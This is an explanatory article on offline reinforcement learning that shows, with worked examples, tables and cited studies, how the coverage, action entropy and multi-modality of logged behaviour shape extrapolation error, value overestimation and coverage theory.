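# How Coverage, Entropy and Multi-Modality of Logged Behaviour Affect Offline Reinforcement Learning

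## Learning a policy from logged behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its usual, online form, the program tries actions, observes what follows and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the program cannot try actions and must find the best decision rule it can from a fixed log of past behaviour, often somebody else's. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medical treatment as a case where this may be the only option. Letting a half-trained program experiment on patients would be unacceptable, but the treatment histories of real patients can serve as the log.

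How well offline learning works depends heavily on the log. The properties that matter most here are which situations and actions it contains (coverage), how evenly the choices are spread (entropy), and whether it mixes several distinct ways of doing the same thing (multi-modality).

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cube across a table with a mug in the middle. For some weeks, two operators, Ana and Ben, steer the arm with a joystick while a computer records every move. The task is to train a controller from the recording without moving the arm again.

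### The decision problem

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in a state *s* (the positions of arm, cube and mug), and the controller picks an action *a* (a heading for the gripper). The controller then receives a reward *r* (for example, 1 when the cube lands on its target, −1 when the mug falls, and 0 otherwise), and the system moves to a next state *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The dataset consists of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*).

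A policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. A good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps until the reward and the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

The Q-function Q^π(*s*,*a*) is the expected discounted return of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

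$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Q-learning turns this equation into a training procedure, the Bellman backup. Suppose a logged move earned no reward and led to a state where the highest current Q-estimate is 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the target for that move is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and training shifts Q(*s*,*a*) towards it. Using the program's own current estimate to compute the target is called bootstrapping.

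The log supplies *s*, *a*, *r* and *s′*, but not *a′*. The maximum is taken over every heading the arm could take from *s′*, including headings that neither operator tried there. These untried headings are out-of-distribution actions, and the error in the estimates at such unsupported state-action pairs is called extrapolation error. An online learner would discover the error by trying the overrated action, which an offline learner cannot do.

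### One behaviour policy for many operators

The behaviour policy β(*a*|*s*) is the rule that chose the actions in the log. With two operators it may seem that there are two such rules. To see why one is enough, start from occupancy, the share of time that a policy spends at each state-action pair:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

For a dataset, the counterpart d^D(*s*,*a*) is the fraction of logged transitions that contain the pair. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the behaviour policy as the conditional distribution of actions observed in the data, which is the joint frequency divided by the state frequency:

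$$\beta(a|s) = \frac{d^{D}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s)}$$

This ratio exists however many people or programs produced the log. If Ana reached the spot in front of the mug 300 times and always went left, and Ben reached it 100 times and always went right, then β(left|*s*) is 0.75 there. At a spot that only Ben ever reached, β is simply Ben's policy. So the blend changes from state to state. If operator *i* contributed a share wᵢ of the transitions, with state frequencies dᵢ(*s*), then

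$$\beta(a|s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)}{\sum_i w_i\,d_i(s)}$$

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for any policy, even one with memory, the memoryless policy built from this ratio has exactly the same occupancy when it runs in the environment. The proof needs a mild finiteness condition, which always holds when γ is below 1. The result also covers a log from an agent that kept learning between episodes, since one can treat the log as coming from a policy that draws one of the agent's successive versions at the start of each episode. Expected return depends only on occupancy, so the blended policy has the same expected return as the mixture it replaces.

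The equivalent memoryless policy may not produce the same sequences of actions as the original. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, there is a single state, and the policy repeats one action *n* times before taking a second action that ends the episode. With *n* = 3 and no discounting, the equivalent memoryless policy chooses the first action with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. Both policies produce episodes of four steps on average, but the original's always last four steps, while the memoryless policy's can last any number of steps from one upwards. This difference does not affect methods that learn from single transitions, but it may affect methods that learn from whole trajectories.

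Because the arm's positions are continuous, hardly any state recurs exactly, and estimating β by counting actions in each state mostly gives ratios of one over one. Practitioners therefore fit a model of β by maximum likelihood. Wu and colleagues call this model the "cloned policy" to distinguish it from the true one. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, which introduced a standard set of benchmark datasets, warn that human demonstrators and hand-written controllers may behave in ways that the chosen model cannot represent.

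### The families of method

Offline methods differ mainly in what they do about the unseen actions inside the maximum.

Unconstrained methods do nothing about them. They run ordinary Q-learning on the log, as in the deep Q-network (DQN), or an actor-critic method such as soft actor-critic (SAC). Actor-critic methods train one network (the critic) to estimate Q and another (the actor) to pick actions with high estimated Q.

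Behaviour cloning does not estimate values. It uses supervised learning to predict the logged actions from the states and ignores rewards, so it cannot favour the better operator. Small errors also compound, because one mistake can lead to states that the log does not contain. Levine and colleagues cite a result that, even when every training label is the optimal action, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the episode length.

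Policy-constraint methods keep the Q-function and tie the learned policy to β, typically by maximising Q minus a penalty for the policy's distance from β. A distribution constraint keeps the learned policy's probabilities close to those of β, while a support constraint only restricts the policy to actions to which β gives non-negligible probability, in any proportions. TD3+BC, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as the minimalist version, implements the penalty by just adding a cloning term to the actor's loss.

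Pessimistic methods leave the policy free and lower the values instead. The best-known one is conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built by adding a penalty to the usual Bellman error:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

Here μ is a distribution that favours actions with high current estimates. Minimising the penalty lowers those estimates and raises the estimates of logged actions. If the weight α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, a lower bound on its true value.

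In-sample methods never use Q-values for unseen actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which replaces the maximum over actions with a second learned function, V(*s*). Training fits V to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared error. At τ = 0.9, this error weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. V therefore settles near the value of the better logged actions, and it approaches the value of the best one as τ approaches 1. Behaviour cloning then trains the policy, giving more weight to actions whose Q exceeds V.

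The reason to learn values is stitching, which means combining parts of different logged trajectories into a better one. Fu and colleagues illustrate it with a log that contains one path from A to B and another from B to C, which a learner can join into a path from A to C. If Ana is quick up to the mug and Ben is quick after it, Bellman backups can combine her first half with his second. Plain cloning has no mechanism for seeking out that combination.

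### The usual datasets and what they contain

Coverage is the extent to which the dataset includes the state-action pairs that the policies of interest would visit. Theoretical analyses measure it with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of a target policy's occupancy to the data distribution. Entropy can measure the spread of β's choices within a state (action entropy, −Σ β(*a*|*s*) log β(*a*|*s*)) or the spread of the whole dataset over state-action pairs (occupancy entropy). Multi-modality means that the likely actions within one state form several separate clusters, called modes, with unlikely actions between them, as when β often goes left or right of the mug but rarely straight ahead.

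Researchers usually make their datasets by training an agent online in a simulator and recording its behaviour at some stage of training. An expert dataset comes from the fully trained agent. It has high returns, covers little beyond the expert's path, and contains close to one action per state, so action entropy is low and there is normally one mode. A medium dataset comes from an agent whose training stopped early. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) puts this agent at about a third of expert performance. Its actions usually have one mode too, but they are worse and somewhat more spread out.

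A noisy expert policy usually takes the expert's action and sometimes acts at random. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a random action 20% of the time. With four available actions, the expert's choice then has probability 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. This distribution still has a single peak at the expert's choice, and its entropy is 0.85 bits, compared with 2 bits for a uniformly random policy. The random actions also lead the agent into states next to the expert's path.

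Random datasets have the highest action entropy and no separate modes, but their coverage is uneven. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) notes that a random policy covers actions well only in the states it can reach. In that paper's grid world with lava, most random walks ended in the lava, and only 3.1% of the trajectories earned any reward. Dataset size can also confound comparisons between random and expert data. On an empty six-by-six grid, a thousand expert episodes produced about 6,000 transitions and a thousand random ones more than 113,000, because the random agent took much longer to finish. *A Dataset Perspective* held the number of transitions fixed, and its random datasets still contained more distinct state-action pairs on average than its expert ones.

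Replay datasets contain everything an agent did while learning, from its first random moves to some level of competence. State coverage is high, and entropy usually is too. The number of modes is hard to predict, because if the agent changed how it acted in a state during training, the data for that state may contain one cluster of actions from the old behaviour and another from the new.

Mixed datasets pool data from different policies. The medium-expert datasets in D4RL are half expert and half worse data, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* calls their distribution multimodal. Within a single state, though, two modes appear only if both policies reach that state and act differently there. *A Dataset Perspective* mixes 80% random with 20% expert data, which gives one peak over an otherwise uniform action distribution. The two-expert dataset in *Offline Reinforcement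 Learning Hands-On* is a clearer multimodal example. A fifth of its trajectories come from an agent that takes a 13-step shortest path past the lava, and the rest from one that takes a safer 17-step path. Where the paths fork, β has two modes, and the better one is less common.

Newer benchmarks vary these properties more deliberately. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides maze datasets called "navigate" (a noisy expert heads for random goals), "stitch" (the trajectories are all short, and the learner must join them) and "explore" (heavy noise and random changes of direction give high coverage but very low quality). Its datasets for a simulated robot arm include a "play" version, collected by scripted controllers that have memory and noise that persists over time, and a "noisy" version, collected by memoryless controllers with independent noise. *Learning Multiple Timescales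 for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on both versions and describes the noisy one as having higher state coverage.

None of the three properties measures how good the logged behaviour was. In a job-scheduling study, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), random schedules contained about 7 to 8.5 times as many distinct state-action pairs as schedules from standard heuristics, but their average quality was similar.

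Logs from outside the laboratory often differ from all of these. Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, argue that safety and cost push people towards nearly deterministic routines, while large-scale collection draws on many people of uneven skill. Each contributor's behaviour therefore has low entropy, but the combined data may have several modes. Wang and colleagues also found that common summary measures of return and exploration overlapped heavily between datasets with different numbers of behaviour policies and different amounts of randomness, so those measures could not reliably show how a dataset was generated.

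The table below shows that the properties need not rise and fall together, using a single state, the spot in front of the mug. The gripper has 16 possible headings, numbered from far left to far right, and the target policy takes heading 12, to the right of the mug. The share of logged choices on that heading is a proxy for coverage. If the target policy instead passed on the left at heading 5, the shares would be 0%, 50% and 12.5%, and the entropy and modes would not change.

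| Invented dataset | Logged headings | Share on the target's heading | Action entropy | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One careful operator | always 12 | 100% | 0 bits | 1 |
| Two careful operators | half 5, half 12 | 50% | 1 bit | 2 |
| One unsteady operator | evenly over 1 to 8 | 0% | 3 bits | 1 |

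## Why unseen actions corrupt value estimates, and why broad data has fewer of them

The unsteady operator in the table above chose headings 1 to 8 equally often and never chose headings 9 to 16. A Q-function trained on that log still returns values for all 16, because a neural network returns a number for any input. Training never checks the values for headings 9 to 16 against logged outcomes, so they depend on the network's random starting weights and on side effects of fitting the other eight. These values matter because the Bellman backup takes its maximum over all 16 headings.

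### From one backup to divergence

Suppose a logged move earned no reward and brought the gripper to the spot in front of the mug. The best logged heading there has an estimated value of 0.7, which is roughly right. Heading 9 would push the cube into the mug, so its true value is negative, but its estimate happens to be 1.3. The maximum selects heading 9, and the target for the logged move becomes 0 + 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, when it should have been about 0.69. The move before that one then gets a target of 1.274. Ten moves back, the target is still 1.18, in a task where no return can exceed 1. The error at heading 9, an unseen action, has corrupted the values of moves that are in the log.

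An estimate of 1.3 may look like bad luck, since errors should be negative as often as positive. The maximum, however, favours the positive ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves a simple version of this. Take a state with *m* actions that all have the same true value, and suppose the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(*m* − 1)). With ten actions and a typical error of 0.3, that is at least 0.1. An older result by Thrun and Schwartz, which *Averaged-DQN* (2016) restates, covers errors that vary uniformly between −ε and ε. The expected overestimate in the target is then at most

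$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

for *n* available actions. At ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.10 for two actions and 0.24 for ten.

Online Q-learning has this bias too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the offline case as the same bias with the added difficulty that the selected action may lie outside the data. More samples of a logged action reduce the random error in its value, but the error at heading 9 does not shrink because that heading is never sampled.

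In the example so far, the error fades by 1% with each step back. The values diverge only if the network also generalises so that raising the value of a logged move raises the value of an unseen one. Suppose the network represents the two so similarly that the unseen value is always 1.1 times the logged one, and that the logged move leads to the state where the unseen action is available. Each round of training then multiplies the logged value by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089, so a value that starts at 0.5 reaches about 35 after 50 rounds and about 2,500 after 100. The value keeps growing if the ratio of unseen to logged value is above 1/0.99, or roughly 1.01, and decays if the ratio is below that.

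Actor-critic methods add another feedback loop. According to *SMAC* (2026), overestimating an unseen action's value shifts the policy towards that action, which the policy then uses in later value targets. *SMAC* still calls value estimation errors the main problem that offline methods try to overcome.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, named the effect bootstrapping error and wrote its accumulation as a recursion. Let ζₖ(*s*,*a*) be the distance between the estimate after *k* rounds and the optimal value Q\*. Let δₖ(*s*,*a*) be the distance between that estimate and the target it was supposed to fit. Then

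$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big]$$

(The published version has the maximum outside the expectation, which makes no difference when transitions are deterministic.) The first term is the new fitting error, and the second is the worst error at the next state, discounted by one step. If the fitting error stayed below some δ at every state and action, the total error could not exceed δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. But training minimises the fitting error only at logged pairs, while the maximum ranges over all actions, so the largest term in the recursion can come from an action that was never logged.

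Kumar and colleagues show how these errors spread in a small grid world. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom right with a little random exploration. Ordinary backups carried large errors from rarely visited state-action pairs into well-covered ones. Backups that only evaluated the behaviour policy spread less error, but they gave the values of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. Restricting the maximum to reasonably likely actions, the idea behind support constraints, worked better than either. Their analysis also gives a performance bound in which a concentrability coefficient multiplies the fitting error.

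### Three causes of extrapolation error

The term "extrapolation error" comes from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, who trace it to three causes.

The first is absent data. If the log has nothing near a state-action pair, the value estimate there can be arbitrarily bad. Heading 9 is an example.

The second, model bias, affects pairs that the log does contain. A backup estimates what follows an action by averaging over the logged outcomes, and in a random environment a few outcomes may not be representative. Suppose a narrow pass beside the mug topples it one time in ten. If the log contains three such passes, there is a 73% chance that the mug stayed upright in all three, and the learner would then treat the move as safe.

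The third cause is training mismatch. Q-learning usually samples transitions uniformly from the log, so each state-action pair influences the network in proportion to how often it occurs. If one heading appears 1/300 as often as another, the network can fit it badly with almost no increase in training loss, even though the learned policy may choose that heading every time. Weighting transitions by how likely the learned policy is to produce them helps, but only with pairs that are in the log, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out and *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) repeats.

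Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on logged data, with values stored in a table, converges to the optimal values of an imaginary environment. In this environment, transitions occur with their logged frequencies, and any unlogged action ends the episode at once with a reward equal to its initial value in the table. The initial value of an unseen action therefore never changes. If the table starts at zero, the learner prefers an unseen action when every logged action in that state is worth less than zero, and ignores it when some logged action is worth more. Starting the table with low values therefore prevents the harm. Low initial values don't give the same protection in a neural network, because every update at a logged state-action pair also changes the values of other pairs.

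For a policy π, the error of the table's values against the true ones satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(p - p_D\big)\Big(r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q_D(s',a')\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

where *p* and *p*_D are the true and the logged probabilities of moving from *s* to *s′* under *a*, and Q_D is the value in the imaginary environment. As in the recursion of Kumar and colleagues, there is a local error and an inherited one. The local error vanishes wherever the logged frequencies match the true ones. In a deterministic environment, a single visit to a pair achieves that, and a policy that stays within the logged pairs has no extrapolation error at all. In a random environment, it may take infinitely many visits.

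### Counting the unseen actions

How many unseen actions a log leaves depends on how the behaviour policy distributed its choices. An action with probability β(*a*|*s*) is missing from all of *N* visits to a state with probability (1 − β(*a*|*s*))^*N*. The expected number of unseen actions in the state is the sum

$$U_N(s) = \sum_a \big(1-\beta(a|s)\big)^N$$

Suppose a state has 10 actions and 20 logged visits. If the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly, each action is missing from the data with probability 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, so on average about 1.2 of the ten are unseen. If an expert takes its best action 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the best action will almost certainly appear in the data. Each of the other nine is missing with probability 0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, so on average about 7.4 are unseen.

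| Visits to the state | Unseen actions, uniform behaviour | Unseen actions, expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 200 | fewer than 0.001 | 1.2 |

The expert needs about ten times as many visits to leave as few actions unseen. This ordering holds generally because (1 − β)^*N* is convex in β. With two or more visits, moving probability from a common action to a rarer one lowers the expected number of unseen actions until the two are equally likely, so the uniform policy gives the minimum.

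If every action's estimate were equally likely to be the highest, the maximum would fall on an unseen action 12% of the time with data from uniform behaviour and 74% of the time with the expert's data. Over ten successive backups, each at a state with the same statistics, the chance of avoiding unseen actions every time would be only 27% with the uniform data and below one in 500,000 with the expert's.

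The formula also shows that a larger dataset does not help when β(*a*|*s*) is zero, because the action is then missing with probability 1 whatever *N* is. Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained soft actor-critic on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and varied the number of samples. Returns were negative, while the Q-values grew so large that the plot needed a logarithmic scale. More data normally cures overfitting, but here it did not close the gap between Q-values and returns, because an expert's extra samples mostly repeat what it has already done.

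Their comparison of data sources supports the same conclusion. They trained an unconstrained actor-critic agent on a million transitions from a uniformly random policy and on a million from a near-optimal one. It often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data, which, they write, "does not illustrate mistakes". Fujimoto and colleagues found a similar result on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, where an unconstrained agent learned successfully from only 5,000 random steps. They attribute this to the problems being small enough for the random policy to cover.

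### What breadth costs at a fixed dataset size

In the ten-action example, uniform behaviour gives each action two visits on average, while the expert's best action gets about 18. If an action's outcomes have standard deviation σ, the standard error of their average is 0.71σ with two visits and 0.24σ with 18. The broad log therefore gives rough estimates of nearly every action, while the expert's log gives a good estimate of only one. Taking the maximum of the rough estimates brings back overestimation, this time from sampling noise. For a simple task with *k* actions and *n* episodes, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a lower bound on this overestimation that scales as σ√(*k* log *k*)/√*n*. Going from 10 to 40 actions with the same number of episodes multiplies the bound by about 2.5.

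Broad behaviour usually also reaches more states, which leaves less data for each one. Suppose a uniform policy spreads the same number of transitions evenly over ten times as many states as the expert. Each state then has 2 visits instead of 20, and on average 8.1 of its ten actions are unseen, compared with 7.4 in the states the expert's log covers. The broad log has fewer unseen actions per state only when it covers less than about seven times as many states as the expert's.

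The count is too crude because it treats every gap as equally harmful. Gaps in some of the extra states may matter little because no good policy enters those states. But the expert's log has no data for the states just off its path, which a slightly wrong policy will soon reach. Randomness in the environment also matters. If outcomes are deterministic, one visit shows what an action does, so spreading data thinly loses little, but if they are very noisy, two visits may be hardly better than none.

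### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well an unconstrained method learns from different logs on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action per state. The offline agent interacted with the environment only for evaluation, and they ran each experiment with five random seeds.

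The "imitation" dataset contained a million transitions from a fully trained DDPG agent. The offline agent quickly learned to take actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. This is expected, since such narrow data leaves many actions unseen.

For the "concurrent" dataset, two DDPG agents trained side by side for a million steps. Only one acted, with modest Gaussian noise (0.1) on its actions, and both learned from the same growing buffer. The acting agent learned normally, and its value estimates stayed stable. The passive agent did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

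The "final buffer" dataset contains every transition from an agent that trained for a million steps with heavy exploration noise (0.5, on motor commands between −1 and 1). Despite the diversity of states and actions, a new agent trained on the whole dataset had highly unstable value estimates and performed significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data.

That result is a problem for the argument from breadth. The buffer may have been less broad than it looked, because the noise spread actions around the agent's current choice, and a million transitions are few for a continuous state space with three motors. DDPG may also be unusually fragile. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi, in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), re-created the final-buffer experiment and found that TD3 could learn from such data offline. TD3 is a successor of DDPG that trains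 two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target, which removes part of the bias towards overestimates. It places no constraint on unseen actions, so diverse data was enough for at least one unconstrained learner that overestimates less than DDPG.

### When the learner only watches

The concurrent experiment is in some ways stranger, because the passive agent received exactly the data that allowed the active agent to succeed. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) generalised this experiment into a method called tandem learning. An active and a passive network of the same design start from different random weights and train on identical batches in the same order, but only the active one chooses actions. With a variant of DQN on 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally performed worse than the active one.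 After 100 million steps, the two disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the active agent's preferred actions and less similar for other actions.

To test how much of this came from bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on targets computed by the active one. The overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only a little. In a harsher test, they froze a trained agent's policy, used it to generate fresh data, and continued training a copy of the agent's network on that data. The copy started out near-optimal but still collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed just as badly when they replaced Q-learning with regression on the observed returns, which involves no maximum and no bootstrapping. The regression fitted the usual actions well but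 some of the rare ones badly, and a greedy policy can fail if even one rare action is overrated.

These experiments correct the standard explanation by showing that unseen or rarely seen actions can ruin a policy even without bootstrapping. Picking the action with the highest estimated value already means maximizing over estimates that have little or no data behind them. Bootstrapping amplifies the errors and carries them to other states.

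The tandem setup also allows a fairly clean test of breadth. The passive agent reached a larger fraction of the active agent's score when the active agent took random actions more often, and a smaller fraction when it acted more greedily. The scores are compared as a fraction because extra randomness also hurts the active agent. As a control, Ostrovski and colleagues added randomness to the environment instead, by making the game sometimes repeat the previous action. This does not add new choices to the data, and it had no substantial effect on the gap between the two agents.

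Mixing policies also helped somewhat. The frozen policy supplied unlimited data from a single source, whereas a frozen replay buffer held a limited amount from many successive versions of the agent. Training on the frozen buffer also ended in collapse, but more slowly. Enlarging the buffer beyond its usual million transitions mostly delayed the passive agent's decline, and training more on the same data made its performance worse. Data from the passive agent itself helped most. Including 10 to 20% of it in each batch reduced the gap substantially, and including 50% removed it. A learner's own data contains the actions it overrates, which even very broad data from another agent may lack.

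### One policy or a whole training history

Two studies of offline learning on Atari games appeared to contradict each other in 2019. *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* used the entire replay history of a DQN agent on 60 games, about 50 million transitions per game. Recent unconstrained algorithms trained only on this log outperformed the fully trained DQN agent. They included QR-DQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, and the paper's own random ensemble mixture (REM), which trains on random blends of many value estimates.

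Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested DQN, QR-DQN and REM on a log from a single policy. For each of nine games, they trained a DQN agent for 10 million steps, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. The agent took random actions a fifth of the time in 80% of episodes and almost never in the rest. All three algorithms performed poorly, and even QR-DQN, clearly the best of them, generally scored below the noisy policy that produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which excludes actions the behaviour policy was unlikely to take, beat every other method on every game. On most games, though, it only matched the behaviour policy without its noise, so it did little more than robust imitation. Methods with stable value estimates also tended to score well.

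The noise in this benchmark adds little breadth. Averaged over episodes, about 16% of the actions were random, so in a game that uses all 18 joystick actions, each non-preferred action appears a little under 1% of the time, similar to the rate for the expert in the worked example. A whole training history adds more breadth, because the agent's preferred action changes as it learns.

The contrast fits the argument from breadth but doesn't isolate it, because the replay log was also five times as large. Size clearly played a part, since the algorithms in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* collapsed when trained on a random 1% of the replay data, even though that sample still came from every stage of training. The studies also used different baselines. One compared its learners with a fully trained DQN agent, and the other with a partly trained one. The safest reading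 is that diversity and size both contributed, and that neither study supports a general conclusion about unconstrained algorithms.

### Continuous actions and generalisation

The count of unseen actions assumed ten discrete choices. Hopper's three motors accept any value in a range, so every particular action has probability zero and practically all actions are unseen, however random the behaviour. Dividing each motor's range into ten parts makes counting possible again, with 1,000 cells. After 20 visits to a state, uniform behaviour leaves about 980 cells empty, and an expert that puts 91% of its choices into one cell leaves about 997, so broad data loses nearly all of its large advantage. Uniform behaviour would need about 2,100 visits to the state to reduce the empty share to 12%. HalfCheetah has six motors, which gives a million cells, and reaching the same share would take about 2.1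 million visits to one state, more than the entire dataset that Kumar and colleagues used.

Yet their unconstrained agent often learned from random data on this kind of robot, probably because the network does not need a sample in every cell. Slightly different commands usually have similar consequences, so a logged action also helps the network estimate the values of nearby actions. Suppose neither the true Q-function nor the learned one changes by more than L per unit of change in the action. An estimate at distance *h* from a logged action is then off by at most the error at that logged action plus 2L*h*. Broad data tightens this bound by shortening the distance to the nearest logged action. For a single motor with commands from −1 to 1, twenty evenly spaced samples leave no command more than 0.05 from the data, while twenty expert samples between 0.9 and 1 leave some commands 1.9 away.

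Higher dimension also reduces this advantage, but less than it reduces the count. Twenty samples on an even grid leave gaps of about 0.37 per motor with three motors and about 0.61 with six. Samples from neighbouring states also pool together, so a state has more effective visits than exact returns.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured how far such generalisation extends beyond expert data. The original version of BCQ proposes actions similar to the logged ones, and a second network adjusts them within a set limit. As the researchers widened this limit on the Hopper imitation data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

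Generalisation can also cause errors when the network treats dissimilar states or actions as similar. In front of the mug, passing left and passing right are both good, and a smooth function fitted to those two actions will tend to give a high value to the action between them, which hits the mug. An example from the same paper, with two states and two actions, shows how expert data can lead to this kind of error. The optimal behaviour takes action 1 in the first state, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, then takes action 0, which earns nothing and leads back. Suppose a learner has seen only this behaviour and estimates each action's value from the nearest states where the data contains that action. It has one example of each action, and at γ = 0.99 it correctly learns values of 50.3 for action 1 in the first state and 49.7 for action 0 in the second. But it also applies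 the 50.3 to action 1 in the second state, so it chooses action 1 there and keeps choosing it for ever. A single sample of action 1 in the second state would have exposed the error.

With deep networks, the effect of architecture is hard to predict. On small control tasks, Ostrovski and colleagues found that the performance gap between passive and active agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. The gap disappeared when the passive network shared all but its last layer with the active one. They take this as indirect evidence that the problem comes from representations that lump together states or actions that the data does not distinguish.

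Current methods therefore allow some generalisation but limit where they rely on it. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) notes that over-generalisation lets errors from unseen actions enter the backups, while strict in-sample methods miss improvements close to the data. It describes a compromise called doubly mild generalisation, in which the policy may move slightly beyond the logged actions. The target is a weighted average of a value that includes these nearby unseen actions and a value from logged actions only.

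*Beyond Penalization* (2026) goes further and uses a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to reconstruct data from noise) to help sort out-of-distribution actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. Across 10,000 logged states, the actions labelled beneficial had clearly higher Q-values than those labelled detrimental. However, those Q-values come from the learned critic, so they show only that the labels agree with the critic, whose estimates for these actions may be wrong.

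## Coverage and the theory of how much data must contain

Coverage theory measures how much each gap in the log matters by comparing how often a policy would visit each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the log. If the robot arm would spend 10% of its time on the best route at a pair that makes up 1% of the log, the ratio of the two frequencies is 10.

### Two concentrability coefficients

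The concentrability coefficient, the largest such ratio, has two main forms, which differ in whose visits count:

$$C_{\text{all}} = \max_{\pi,\,h,\,s,\,a}\frac{P^{\pi}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} \qquad\qquad C^{*} = \max_{s,\,a}\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

The first form comes from *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019). The maximum is taken over every time step *h* and every policy π, including policies that change from step to step. A small value means that the log contains everything that any policy could reach. This form simplifies an idea that Rémi Munos introduced in 2003. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), Munos's version was stricter because it also required exploratory data over states, and later versions, beginning with Szepesvári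 and Munos in 2005, bounded a ratio for each time step.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the second form, C\*, which counts only the visits of an optimal policy π\*. If the log came from that policy, C\* is 1. It grows as other behaviour makes up more of the log, and it is infinite if the log lacks something the optimal policy does.

The two forms can differ greatly. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of two slot-machine arms and a log that consists mostly of pulls of the good arm. If the bad arm makes up 1% of the log, C\* is about 1.01, but C_all is 100 because it also counts the policy that always pulls the bad arm, which nobody wants to learn.

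### A ten-step example

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with one right action and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only by choosing the right action at all ten steps. Theorists call this kind of task a combination lock.

For tasks of fixed length, one can compute the ratios separately for each step, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) does. The optimal policy takes all ten right actions in every episode. A behaviour policy that chooses uniformly between two actions does so in one episode out of 2^10, so the ratio at the last step is 1024. One that is right 90% of the time does so in 35% of episodes, so its ratio is 0.9^−10, or about 2.9.

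| Chance of the right action | Action entropy per step | C\* | C_all | Completed runs per 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1024 | 1024 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 2.9 | 26 | 349 |
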